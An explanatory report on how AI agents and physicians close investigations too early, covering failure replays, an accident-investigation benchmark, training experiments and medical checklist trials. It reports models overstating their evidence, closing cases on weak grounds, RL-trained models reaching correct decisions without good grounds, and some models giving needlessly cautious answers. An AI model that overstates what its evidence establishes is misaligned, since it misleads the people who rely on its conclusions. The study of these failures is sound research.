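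Some failures have no decisive step. *Before the Fall* replays runs from later points and compares how often they fail with how often the agent fails from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small models, 13 developed during the run, 5 were likely from the outset, and 7 gave unstable results when replayed. If an agent nearly always fails a task when run from the start, its trace may still show anchoring, but the task's difficulty better explains the failure.

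Researchers can also create failures whose cause they know. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs, each made by exactly replaying the successful beginning of a run and then inserting an error. This method gives much clearer labels than reading old traces, but the inserted errors may differ from the errors agents make on their own.

### Knowledge, access or reasoning

Once replays have shown that a step mattered, the developer has to find out why the agent went wrong there. It is best to check the agent's knowledge first, then its access to evidence, and then its reasoning. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't know a possible cause, or can't reach the evidence for it, may seem to have ignored it.

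**Can the model name the right cause when asked directly?** The developer should describe the findings in a new session, without the agent's earlier theory. For the checkout outage, the developer could ask what might make memory use jump within minutes while requests wait for a database connection. The question shouldn't mention the connection limit, because recognising a cause is easier than thinking of it. If the model never suggests a shortage of connections in several attempts, it probably lacks the relevant knowledge, and documentation may help more than a reminder to consider alternatives. This check is easier with agents than with physicians, because a new session contains no memory of the failed run.

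**Could the agent reach the deciding evidence?** It needed a suitable tool, permission to use it, and enough steps left. Ma and colleagues found that some of their corrections failed because the web-browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or process PDFs. After they fixed both problems, corrections to the instructions solved three cases that had been inconclusive. A reviewer who read only the traces might have blamed the agent's reasoning when the cause was a missing tool.

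If the agent had the knowledge and the evidence but still didn't use them, the remaining explanation is a failure of reasoning. The developer can narrow it down by adding the entry about the connection limit to the agent's context and replaying the run. If the agent now gives the right answer, its main failing was not looking for the entry. If it still blames a leak, it is failing to use evidence it has.

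Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied this last problem in 14 models. In a well-known example, most leading models advised a user to walk to a nearby car wash, even though the car has to be there too. The researchers tested the models on 100 such scenarios. They also wrote versions that stated the hidden requirement and versions in which it no longer applied.

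A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of two open models could usually tell whether the requirement applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Copying internal activity from the version that stated the requirement into the version that left it implicit made Qwen3-14B about 600 times more likely to give the right answer relative to the tempting wrong one. The same change made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

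Li and colleagues conclude that the models had the information but did not use it in their decisions. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-14B. A classifier can detect differences that don't affect the model's answer, so its success with GPT-OSS-20B doesn't prove that the model had usable knowledge.

They also found that seven of the 14 models tended to give the cautious answer even when the requirement no longer applied, so a right answer can be misleading. Prompts that told models to reason step by step or list preconditions raised average accuracy on the original scenarios by only 1 to 4 percentage points and sharply lowered accuracy on the versions without the requirement. A developer should therefore also test the agent on a similar outage that a memory leak did cause. If the agent blames the connection limit there too, its right answer in the original outage is weak evidence of good reasoning.

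## Measuring and training the decision to stop investigating

An agent that knows the possible causes and can access the evidence still has to decide when it has seen enough. Most tests of agents don't measure this decision because they score only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a confirmed cause. Test sets also tend to contain only cases with a known cause, so they don't penalize an agent for always naming one.

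### Cases that should stay open

Bi and colleagues built a test in which leaving a case open can be the right answer. Their 731 cases include 140 from four boards that investigate transport and chemical accidents, 142 from US aviation accident reports and 130 from US investigations of vehicle defects. Official reports determine whether these cases should close. The other 319 cases, server incidents at a large internet company, had no official reports, so a language model, GPT-6 Sol, labelled which ones should close. When the same model later investigated 39 of the server cases it had labelled as ones that should close, it closed only 5. The main results therefore exclude the server incidents.

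An agent starts with a question about the cause, a short brief, a few items of evidence, and an index of the remaining items with neutral titles. The median case has 115 items and the largest has 682. In each turn, the agent writes a note with its current hypotheses, what the new evidence supports or weakens, and which check would best tell them apart. It can then request up to 12 more items. Within 15 turns, it must answer either "case closed", with a cause and the evidence for it, or "case not closed", with what it has established, what is missing, and a provisional assessment.

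In one case, a small aircraft that had twice failed to climb took off a third time, reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A compression test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons, so the case should stay open.

Three models handled it differently:

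- Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, took the cylinder reading as a sign of a serious engine defect, blamed engine failure and closed the case.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers chose as their frontier model, attributed the accident to reduced engine power. It wrote that the mechanical reason for the low compression could not be determined, but it closed the case anyway.
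- A version of the 9B model that the researchers had trained left the case open. It pointed out that the test had no oversight, that the records were missing and that nobody could reach the examiner.

Gemini's answer is less clearly wrong than the first model's, because the official report also established a loss of power. Gemini's decision counts as an error because, under the scoring rule, a case stays open when the report establishes an event but not its cause. Some of Gemini's other errors may also be disagreements about how far back an explanation has to go. A developer who copies this design should tell the agent what level of explanation is required.

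### Testing whether the evidence made the difference

The simplest measure compares the agent's decision with the official one. Bi and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of case:

balanced accuracy = (share of closable cases closed + share of undetermined cases left open) / 2

An agent that closes every case scores 50%, as does one that never closes any.

However, an agent can score well without using the evidence. Of the 64 test cases with official reports, 23 should close and 41 should not. The four accident boards supply 18 of the 23 closable cases but only 5 of the 41 undetermined ones. Suppose a rule closes every case from the boards and leaves every aviation and vehicle case open. It gets 18 of the 23 and 36 of the 41 right:

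(18/23 + 36/41) / 2 ≈ (0.783 + 0.878) / 2 ≈ 0.830

An agent could therefore score 83.0 just by recognising where a case came from. To check for this, Bi and colleagues also calculate balanced accuracy within each source and average the results. On this measure, the rule scores exactly 50, because it gives the same answer to every case from a given source. The measure depends mostly on the board cases, since only three aviation cases and two vehicle cases in the test should close.

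A more direct check is to change the evidence. For each closable case, the researchers made one version without the items that supported the conclusion and a control version without the same number of other items. An agent that relies on the evidence should close only the control. The control is needed because an agent might refuse to close any case with missing items. This design is stricter than removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question, because the agent gets no sign that an answer is missing.

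In one vehicle case, the file contained thousands of warranty claims for side air bags, a record of the manufacturer's campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the air bags disabled. The trained model closed the case when two unrelated items were missing. When the repair record and the crash tests were missing instead, it left the case open, writing that the warranty claims suggested a faulty component but did not prove why the parts had failed. The untrained model closed the case on the warranty claims alone.

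A developer could test an agent on the checkout outage in the same way, by deleting the change-log entry about database connections in one version and an irrelevant entry in the other. The deleted fact can easily remain elsewhere in the file, such as in an engineer's message. Bi and colleagues prepared 62 cases like this, and only 20 passed a check for such repetition. The researchers also removed only the items that GPT-6 Sol had cited, so an agent might still have other good grounds for closing the case.

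Finally, GPT-6 Sol graded each answer against the official report using a fixed checklist: whether the agent named the right cause, whether it overstated its evidence by presenting a suggestion as established, whether it cited supporting evidence for its claims and had read that evidence, and whether it addressed other explanations.

| Measure | Untrained 9B model | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9B model after fine-tuning | 9B model after reinforcement learning |
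|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closable cases closed | 81% | 100% | 45% | 81% |
| Undetermined cases left open | 19% | 59% | 94% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 49.9 | 79.3 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Balanced accuracy within sources | 48.2 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 74.1 |
| Fall in closures when key evidence is missing, compared with control | 6 points | 7 points | 26 points | 16 points |
| Right cause named | 54% | 84% | 56% | 62% |
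| Evidence overstated | 97% | 91% | 35% | 38% |
| Right cause without overstatement | 3% | 9% | 43% | 36% |

Gemini was the best of the four at finding causes, but it closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases. It still closed 93% of the closable cases after the researchers removed the key evidence. A model can evidently be good at identifying likely causes without being able to tell whether it has established one. But the removal test used only 23 cases with official reports, so the difference between Gemini and the fine-tuned model on that test is uncertain.

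The overstatement figures depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged overstatement in 55% of Gemini's answers and 11% of the fine-tuned model's. On a shared sample of 50 answers, none of them Gemini's, GPT-6 Sol flagged 70%, Grok 4.7 flagged 72% and Sonnet 5 flagged 28%. Agreement between GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5 was low (kappa 0.15). GPT-6 Sol also wrote the training examples, so its judgments may favour models trained to write like it. All three judges flagged much less overstatement after training, so the improvement is better supported than any particular rate.

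### Teaching a model to leave a case open

Bi and colleagues trained the 9B model in two stages. In the first, GPT-6 Sol wrote example investigations. It was given the official analysis and the correct decision, and it planned which evidence to request in each turn and what to conclude. A program rejected plans that cited unrequested evidence or contradicted the official decision. GPT-6 Sol then scored the rest on criteria such as whether they represented the evidence honestly. Of 1,345 attempts, 518 passed. Repairs and additions brought the total to 731, of which 545 were used for training. Because GPT-6 Sol could see the correct decision while writing, the examples lead directly to it, without the false starts of a real investigation.

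Fine-tuning on these examples greatly reduced overstatement but hardly changed how often the model named the right cause. The model also became too cautious, closing fewer than half of the cases it should have. When it left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, whereas Gemini always did. Without that detail, a "not closed" result does little to help an engineer decide what to check next.

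The researchers repeated the training with certain parts of the examples removed. A model trained only on cases that should close never left a case open, and it overstated its evidence in 84% of its answers. Training only on such cases is therefore a poor way to teach an agent when to stop. Another version left out the ledger, a running list that marks each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened. Its balanced accuracy did not differ clearly from that of the full version, but removing the key evidence reduced its closures by only 9 points, compared with 26 for the full version. The untrained model still overstated its evidence in 95% of its answers when instructed to keep such a ledger.

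In the second stage, the model investigated cases on its own and a program rewarded it for each run:

reward = D + s

D is +1 if the decision to close the case or leave it open was correct and −1 otherwise. The penalty s is zero or negative and covers faults such as citing evidence the model had not read or taking more than six turns. The model investigated each case eight times, and training reinforced the runs that scored higher than the others.

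This raised balanced accuracy from 69.2 to 83.3, about the same as the rule that uses only the source. Balanced accuracy within sources rose from 60.4 to 74.1, which is better evidence that the model had learned to distinguish the cases themselves. Both final figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the final version partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases. After training, however, the model's decisions depended less on the key evidence, and the share of its answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%. This may be because a correct decision earned the same reward whether or not the model had good grounds for it.

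Rewarding good reasoning directly did not solve the problem. When Bi and colleagues added the judge's checklist score to the reward for every run, the model came to close only 17% of the closable cases. They suspect the cause was cases where all eight runs reached the wrong decision. Training still reinforced the wrong answers with higher checklist scores, which would have made the model less likely to close cases. Counting the checklist score only when the decision was right prevented this, but raised balanced accuracy only to 73.0.

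The training also did not carry over well to new kinds of investigation. The fine-tuned model closed none of the 18 cloud software faults it should have closed, even though server incidents made up 44% of its training examples. The version with reinforcement learning closed 7%. On 20 medical cases, the fine-tuned model left open 92% of those without a confirming finding but closed only 25% of those with one. Gemini closed all the cases with a confirming finding but left only 33% of the others open. A developer should therefore test a trained agent on the kind of case it will face, and measure separately how often it closes cases it should close and how often it leaves open cases it should leave open.

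### Deciding whether another question is worth asking

Cases with the decisive evidence removed can also be used for training. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used them to teach a 3-billion-parameter model when to end a simulated medical interview. After each of the patient's answers, a separate model tried to make a diagnosis from the conversation so far. The researchers looked for a single answer that raised this model's success rate by at least 50%, and labelled that point "stop". They then replaced only the last question and answer with a less useful pair, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".

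The two versions are equally long and almost identical, so the model has to learn which information matters. In the conversations Liu and colleagues examined, a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the interview grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. After training on the matched pairs, it tended to stop just after the decisive answer.

The researchers also trained a version on the pairs with written reasons for each decision. On 102 test conversations, the untrained model made the right decision 57% of the time, the model trained on pairs alone 85%, and the model trained on pairs with reasons 66%. Liu and colleagues still think the reasons help the model generalise, because a simple classifier did better when it used the internal activity of the model trained with reasons. But they tested the classifier on only about 30 conversations, so the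 difference could easily be due to chance.

Their training objective allows for the cost of asking questions. In simplified form, it is

value of stopping after t questions = γᵗ × probability of a correct diagnosis

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a diagnosis would be right 60% of the time after three questions and 85% after six. If γ is 0.95, stopping after three is worth 0.51 and stopping after six is worth 0.62, so the extra questions pay off. If γ is 0.85, the values are 0.37 and 0.32, and it is better to stop. A check that costs almost nothing, such as reading a change log, calls for a γ close to 1. A brain biopsy calls for a much lower one.

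Liu and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient when a diagnosis is likely to be right, and their task has no "undetermined" option. For the accident investigations, Bi and colleagues require the evidence to establish the cause. Under the first standard, an agent might reasonably have blamed the aircraft's weak cylinder if that was the best available guess. The right standard depends on how the diagnosis will be used. A good guess may be enough for restarting a server, but it is not enough for an official accident report.

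### Runs that settle on the same path

Both training methods need labels that show when the evidence was sufficient. A developer without labels might instead run the agent several times and see whether it keeps settling on the same approach. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text at given points in the model's processing.

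They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for facts. At the fourth step, they compared the hidden states from every pair of runs:

similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of runs and hᵢ is the hidden state in run i. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Ten runs give 45 pairs. The stability of the agent's behaviour was measured by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by its mean. This ratio is low when every run takes 12 or 13 steps and high when runs take anywhere from 5 to 25.

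The more similar a question's hidden states were, the less its runs varied (correlation −0.35). The relationship also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. It was strong on the easy questions (−0.57) but absent on the hard ones (−0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

Much of the relationship also arises because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stability better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added nothing significant. A developer who wants to know whether runs are converging may therefore learn more by comparing the text they retrieve, which doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

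Stability also did not indicate that an answer was right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model usually answered correctly and 0.93 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not significant. If an agent blames a memory leak in all ten runs on the checkout outage, it may have read the same memory graph and missed the same log each time.

Mehta and Datta then added a prompt after the agent's third step that told it to commit to a specific strategy and follow it through. The prompt ended with "Do not change strategies or start over; build on what you have learned." Any extra text might affect an agent, so they gave a second group of runs a neutral prompt of matching token length, which told the agent to continue as it normally would. A third group received no extra text.

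| Prompt after step 3 | Variability in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Commitment | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler and by 15% compared with no extra text, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The filler group let the researchers test whether the prompt's wording mattered or just the interruption. Part of the 28% may reflect disruption by the filler, so using only that comparison might have overstated the benefit. Accuracy did not improve, and the agent still failed all four questions it had consistently got wrong. Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt in general because it can reinforce a mistaken interpretation.

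They also acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its conclusion. Their measure can show that a run has settled, but not whether it settled too soon.

### A weak first list and a strong final diagnosis

An investigation can also become too narrow long before it ends. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested this stage separately in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They gave 21 chatbots 29 published medical cases, revealing each in steps and asking in turn for a differential diagnosis, suitable tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. They ran each case three times with web search turned off.

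The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. They did best on the final diagnosis, which they got right more than 90% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, whereas physicians keep several possibilities open.

The scoring may exaggerate this gap. An answer about the differential counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judges eight possible diagnoses, with 80% accuracy on each and independent errors, would get the whole list right only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time, a failure rate of 83%. When the researchers analyzed average accuracy, the gap between the differential and the final diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points.

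A failure also doesn't show premature closure, since a model that listed too many diseases would fail too. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's account of the study, links the weak differentials to missing information. But the early questions gave the model less information than the later ones and also asked for something different. Giving a model the full case and asking for a differential would help show whether the weak differentials came from the missing information or from the task itself.

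To summarise performance, Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a five-sided chart and divided the enclosed area by the largest possible area. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in the order they appear around the chart, this score, called PrIME-LLM, is

(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The combined score multiplies accuracies, so a model with 88% accuracy in every area would score about 0.77. This spreads the models out more than an average does. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64, while average accuracy for all 21 models lay between 0.81 and 0.90. But the score and the average ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the separate results for each stage are more informative than the combined score.

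Between January and December 2025, the researchers tested models ranging from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors. They left optional reasoning settings off and gave the models no tools. Models built for reasoning still scored higher on average (0.76 compared with 0.67), although they too were weakest on differential diagnosis. The study did not include physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done better under the same strict scoring.

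## What trials of checklists, time-outs and reflection found in medicine

Researchers have tested checklists, planned pauses and structured reflection as remedies for premature closure and other diagnostic errors. On average, these tools improve diagnosis slightly. They seem to help most when they supply knowledge the physician lacks, and they sometimes do harm on easy cases.

### Ways to prompt a second look

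Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, proposed three kinds of checklist that they had used in their own practices but not formally tested. The first is a general process checklist, which covers how to reason about any patient. The second is a content checklist for differential diagnosis, which lists the possible causes of a particular symptom. Ely wrote 46 of these, for complaints such as chest pain and dizziness. The third uses cognitive forcing, which builds a check into the work so that the physician can't finish without doing the check. A cash machine that holds back the money until the customer has taken the card works the same way.

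Diagnostic time-outs and guided reflection can be used with or without a checklist. The sample item on guided reflection below comes from Lambe, Hevey and Kelly's *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), and the other sample items come from Ely and colleagues.

| Intervention | What the physician does | Sample item or step |
|---|---|---|
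| Process checklist | Reviews how they reached the diagnosis | "Was I comprehensive?" |
| Content checklist | Compares the patient with a list of causes | For a fast heartbeat: pulmonary embolus, marked as dangerous and commonly missed |
| Diagnostic time-out | Pauses to reconsider before acting | "Why can't this be something else?" |
| Cognitive forcing | Makes a required check before finalising the diagnosis | For an ankle injury: check for a cold foot or abnormal sensation |
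| Guided reflection | Weighs the evidence for and against several diagnoses | Find details in the case that count against the first diagnosis |

Ely used the checklist for breathlessness with a 90-year-old woman who had lung disease, heart disease and metastatic cancer. Four days earlier, the clinic had treated her for a flare-up of the lung disease and sent her home. This time treatment cleared her wheezing, but she still felt breathless. Ely and a resident went through the list, which prompted them to order a blood test and then a scan. The scan showed blood clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warn against reading too much into this success, because many other reviews of the checklists changed nothing and many led to further tests that came back negative.

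They also doubt that checklists will work as well in diagnosis as in aviation. Pilots read theirs aloud as a team, at an obvious moment such as just before take-off. A physician usually diagnoses alone and in silence, sometimes over months. It's also hard to tell whether someone has completed a checklist item that only involves thinking.

### A small average gain

The best overall estimate comes from Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. They combined 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. The results varied widely, partly because participants in three of the studies had trained with the tool before the researchers measured its effect. In the remaining 26 studies, the average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.29. Apart from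 a small correction for sample size,

g = (mean score with the tool − mean score without it) / standard deviation of individual scores

In Lambe, Hevey and Kelly's experiment, the standard deviation of students' accuracy was about 25 percentage points. On that scale, an effect size (g) of 0.20 is a gain in accuracy of about 5 points, with an interval from 2.5 to about 7.

The researchers found no significant differences between subgroups, so their analysis can't show which tools work best or who benefits most. AHRQ notes that in some studies checklists helped novices more than experts, and helped more with complex cases than simple ones, but that the evidence on case difficulty is inconsistent. It also says the experiments may overstate the benefit, because researchers often chose difficult cases and made participants use the checklist every time, whereas physicians in a clinic see many easy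 cases and may use a checklist only occasionally.

### Supplying knowledge or asking for more thought

An experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, which AHRQ describes, compared a content checklist with a process checklist. Medical students first diagnosed cases intuitively, then used either a list of possible diagnoses for the case (the content checklist) or Ely's general checklist (the process checklist). Using a checklist lowered accuracy on easy cases. The list of diagnoses raised accuracy on difficult cases, but the general checklist did not.

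This pattern is not visible in the overall averages. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues (2022) report in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* that the students' accuracy across all cases was 60% before they used any checklist, 67% with the list of diagnoses and 62% with the general checklist. Only the list of diagnoses produced a significant gain. A hospital that looked only at these averages might introduce the list for every patient, including those with simple problems.

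Other process checklists have also done poorly. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested four questions with the acronym SLOW, including "what if the opposite is true?", on cases designed to induce bias. Al-Khafaji and colleagues report that participants who used the questions averaged 2.8 out of 10 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who did not, a difference that was not significant. It is much easier to be careless when answering a question about one's own thinking than when checking whether a foot is cold, although O'Sullivan and Schofield call SLOW a forcing tool.

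A content checklist can help only if it includes the correct diagnosis. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 tests. One group gave only a final diagnosis. The researchers asked a second group to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. A third group received the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis for three of the six patients, and the researchers warned students that it might be incomplete.

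| Condition | Correct diagnosis on the student's own list | Final diagnosis correct | Time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | No list made | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Prompt | 69% | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| Checklist without the correct diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |
| Checklist with the correct diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |

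Students' diagnoses became significantly more accurate only when the checklist contained the correct diagnosis. The checklist did not significantly change how many tests students ordered or how relevant those tests were, so the gain probably came from reminding them of the disease. Having a checklist also made students more confident, even when it omitted the correct diagnosis. An incomplete list could therefore make a physician less inclined to reconsider a wrong diagnosis.

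Kämmer and colleagues argue that this calls the overall benefit of such checklists into question, because no list can include every disease. Their averages suggest a more favourable conclusion. If the checklist contains the correct diagnosis for a share c of patients, then

expected accuracy = 0.75c + 0.43(1 − c)

This exceeds the 49% of students without a checklist whenever c is above about 0.19. Even a fairly incomplete list would help on average, although the 43% is imprecise (interval 32% to 53%) and the checklist added about a minute per case. Patients with diseases too unusual to be on the list would do worse.

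The experiment also shows that students can think of the right diagnosis and still not choose it. With the prompt alone, they wrote down the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%. A reminder to consider alternatives doesn't help a student who has already listed the correct diagnosis but can't tell that it fits better.

### Checklists of actions

Al-Khafaji and colleagues sorted checklists by the part of the work they address. "Task" items tell the physician to do something, such as calculate the heart rate from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. "Cognitive" items concern the physician's thinking and include questions about bias and lists of possible diagnoses. Five of seven studies of checklists with task items found fewer errors, compared with four of ten studies of checklists with cognitive items. The researchers therefore recommend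 more work on task items.

Three of the studies appear in both counts. Without them, task checklists succeeded in four studies out of four and cognitive checklists in two out of seven, which makes the contrast look even stronger. However, one researcher, Sibbald, led all four task studies. Three tested the same checklist for reading ECGs, and the fourth tested a checklist for examining the heart. The comparison is therefore better evidence about a few well-defined tasks in cardiology than about task checklists in general.

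For those tasks, the gains could be large. In one experiment, the ECG checklist reduced errors from 1.04 to 0.39 per recording and added only about 11 seconds. In another, participants who used the checklist corrected 0.27 errors per recording, compared with 0.04 for those given only a prompt to think analytically. But when Sibbald and colleagues later compared the ECG checklist with a debiasing checklist and with no checklist, they found no significant difference among the three.

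Whether a study finds an improvement may depend as much on its method as on the kind of checklist. Four of the five before-and-after studies in the review reported an improvement, compared with two of the six randomized trials. Without a separate control group, researchers can't tell how much of an improvement comes from the checklist and how much from looking at the same case again.

In the study of heart examinations, the checklist's success also depended on whether participants could repeat the examination. The checklist raised accuracy on a simulator from 46% to 51%, but only participants who could examine the simulator again benefited. The others had little use for a reminder to listen for a particular heart sound, because they could no longer listen.

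### Guided reflection and extra time

Reviews have found more support for guided reflection than for process checklists. In guided reflection, the physician writes down a first diagnosis, finds details in the case that support or contradict it, does the same for some alternatives, and ranks them all. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found that guided reflection and cognitive forcing consistently improved physicians' reasoning. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies and calculated an average effect of 0.38 for reflection, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.52. They concluded that the effectiveness of the other strategies was unknown.

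That effect is nearly twice the 0.20 that Staal, Hooftman and colleagues found, but the two reviews covered different interventions. Prakash and colleagues recommend reflection as a form of teaching, in which physicians practise on some cases and do better on later ones. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues reviewed tools meant for use while diagnosing a patient. Reflection could therefore help physicians learn without doing much to improve the diagnosis they are making at the time.

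Lambe, Hevey and Kelly tested whether reflection improves the current diagnosis, using 186 medical students and four written cases. A control group gave its first impression. The other two groups filled in a reflection table that asked for either two or six alternative diagnoses, though students asked for six gave only three on average. The final diagnosis was correct in 47% of cases in the control group, 42% with the short table and 41% with the long one, but these differences were not statistically significant.

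As in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, students often named the right diagnosis without choosing it. The right diagnosis was somewhere in the table in about 70% of cases in both reflection groups. Students changed their first diagnosis in 70 cases, correcting a wrong one in 30 and abandoning a correct one in 40.

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly suggest that students may already reason analytically when asked for a first impression, so reflection would add little. The cases were also difficult but not complex, and earlier studies had found benefits mainly in complex cases. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reflection helps experienced physicians diagnose complex cases.

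Extra time alone doesn't seem to help much either. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) found that 117 internal medicine residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over incorrect ones. If errors came mainly from fast, intuitive thinking, the incorrect diagnoses should have taken less time. The comparison was within each resident, so better diagnosticians working faster can't explain the difference.

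Residents probably spent more time on the cases they found hard, so this finding doesn't prove that thinking longer is useless. The researchers also tried to induce availability bias with the method Mamede and colleagues used, but it had no significant effect this time, so they could not properly test whether errors caused by bias are made faster than other errors.

Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave 18 trainees in maxillofacial surgery 15 minutes for ten written cases and another 18 trainees 30 minutes. The two groups made similar numbers of errors, but the trainees given 30 minutes averaged only 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 in the other group. In a separate comparison of the same size, differential diagnosis checklists made no significant difference. With only 18 people per group, either experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

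### When a second look does more good than harm

A second look can repair a wrong diagnosis or spoil a correct one. Let p be the share of diagnoses that are correct at first, r the share of wrong ones that the second look repairs, and h the share of correct ones that it spoils. Afterwards, the share of correct diagnoses is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting the original p gives the net gain:

net gain = (1 − p)r − ph

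A second look leaves overall accuracy unchanged when the initial accuracy p equals r / (r + h), where r is the share of wrong diagnoses it corrects and h is the share of correct diagnoses it spoils. It raises accuracy when p is below that value and lowers it when p is above. For example, if a second look corrects 20% of wrong diagnoses and spoils 5% of correct ones, the break-even point is 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%.

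| Correct at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 2.5 points | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 95% | 1 point | 4.75 points | −3.75 points |

The second look is equally good at correcting errors in all three rows. It does harm in the last row because there are few errors to correct and many right diagnoses that it could change to wrong ones.

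This could explain why checklists lowered accuracy on Shimizu's easy cases, and why a content checklist raised it on the difficult ones but the general checklist did not. A list of diagnoses can remind students of a disease they had forgotten, whereas the question "Was I comprehensive?" gives them no new information, so it probably repairs fewer errors. If a general checklist repairs 5% of wrong diagnoses and spoils 5% of correct ones, it raises accuracy by only 1 percentage point even when just 40% of first diagnoses are correct. An experiment of ordinary size would not detect that. Both r and h probably vary with difficulty too, and researchers would have to count repaired and spoiled diagnoses separately to test this explanation.

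Lambe, Hevey and Kelly counted the diagnoses that reflection corrected and those it made wrong, which allows a rough estimate of both rates. The 70 changed diagnoses made up 17% of the total, which implies about 410 cases. About 47% of the first impressions in the reflection groups were correct. Reflection therefore corrected roughly 30 of 218 wrong diagnoses (14%) and made 40 of 194 correct ones wrong (21%). At those rates, reflection lowers accuracy when more than about 40% of first impressions are correct, as they were here. Average accuracy fell somewhat further than the counts imply, so the counts may leave out some cases. Chance could easily account for the difference between 30 and 40, but the counts show that an intervention with no clear overall effect can still change many diagnoses in both directions.

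An intervention can also lead clinicians to see a problem where there is none. Al-Khafaji and colleagues describe a trial in which emergency medicine residents read ECGs with a checklist of dangerous causes of fainting. The checklist did not significantly improve their overall scores, and residents who used it were more likely than those without it to call a normal recording abnormal.

The rule makes routine second looks hard to justify, because most first diagnoses are correct. At an initial accuracy of 87.5%, the middle of the usual estimates, a second look that corrects 20% of errors improves overall accuracy only if it changes fewer than about 3% of correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

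However, the rule counts every diagnosis equally, and some errors matter much more than others. Missing a blood clot in the lungs can be fatal, while wrongly suspecting one may lead only to an unnecessary scan. If repairing a wrong diagnosis does w times as much good as spoiling a correct one does harm, the net benefit becomes w(1 − p)r − ph. In the last row of the table, the net benefit of the second look would be zero if w were 4.75. A physician looking for a dangerous disease might reasonably accept more false alarms than correct catches. The formula also leaves out the time spent and the tests ordered.

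### Time-outs with real patients

Trials in ordinary care are few and mostly small. Al-Khafaji and colleagues describe a randomized trial, published by Ely in 2015, in which primary care physicians used differential diagnosis checklists with real patients. The physicians considered an average of 6.5 diagnoses per patient with the checklist and 3.4 without it. The error rate was 11.2% with the checklist and 17.8% without it, but the difference was not significant.

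A reduction of that size would be valuable, but a trial would need about 440 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Veeva's *Diagnostic time out*, a registry entry that appears to describe the same trial, lists 114 patients in total. The researchers planned the study as a pilot for a larger one. Physicians were to take the time-out after finishing the history and examination.

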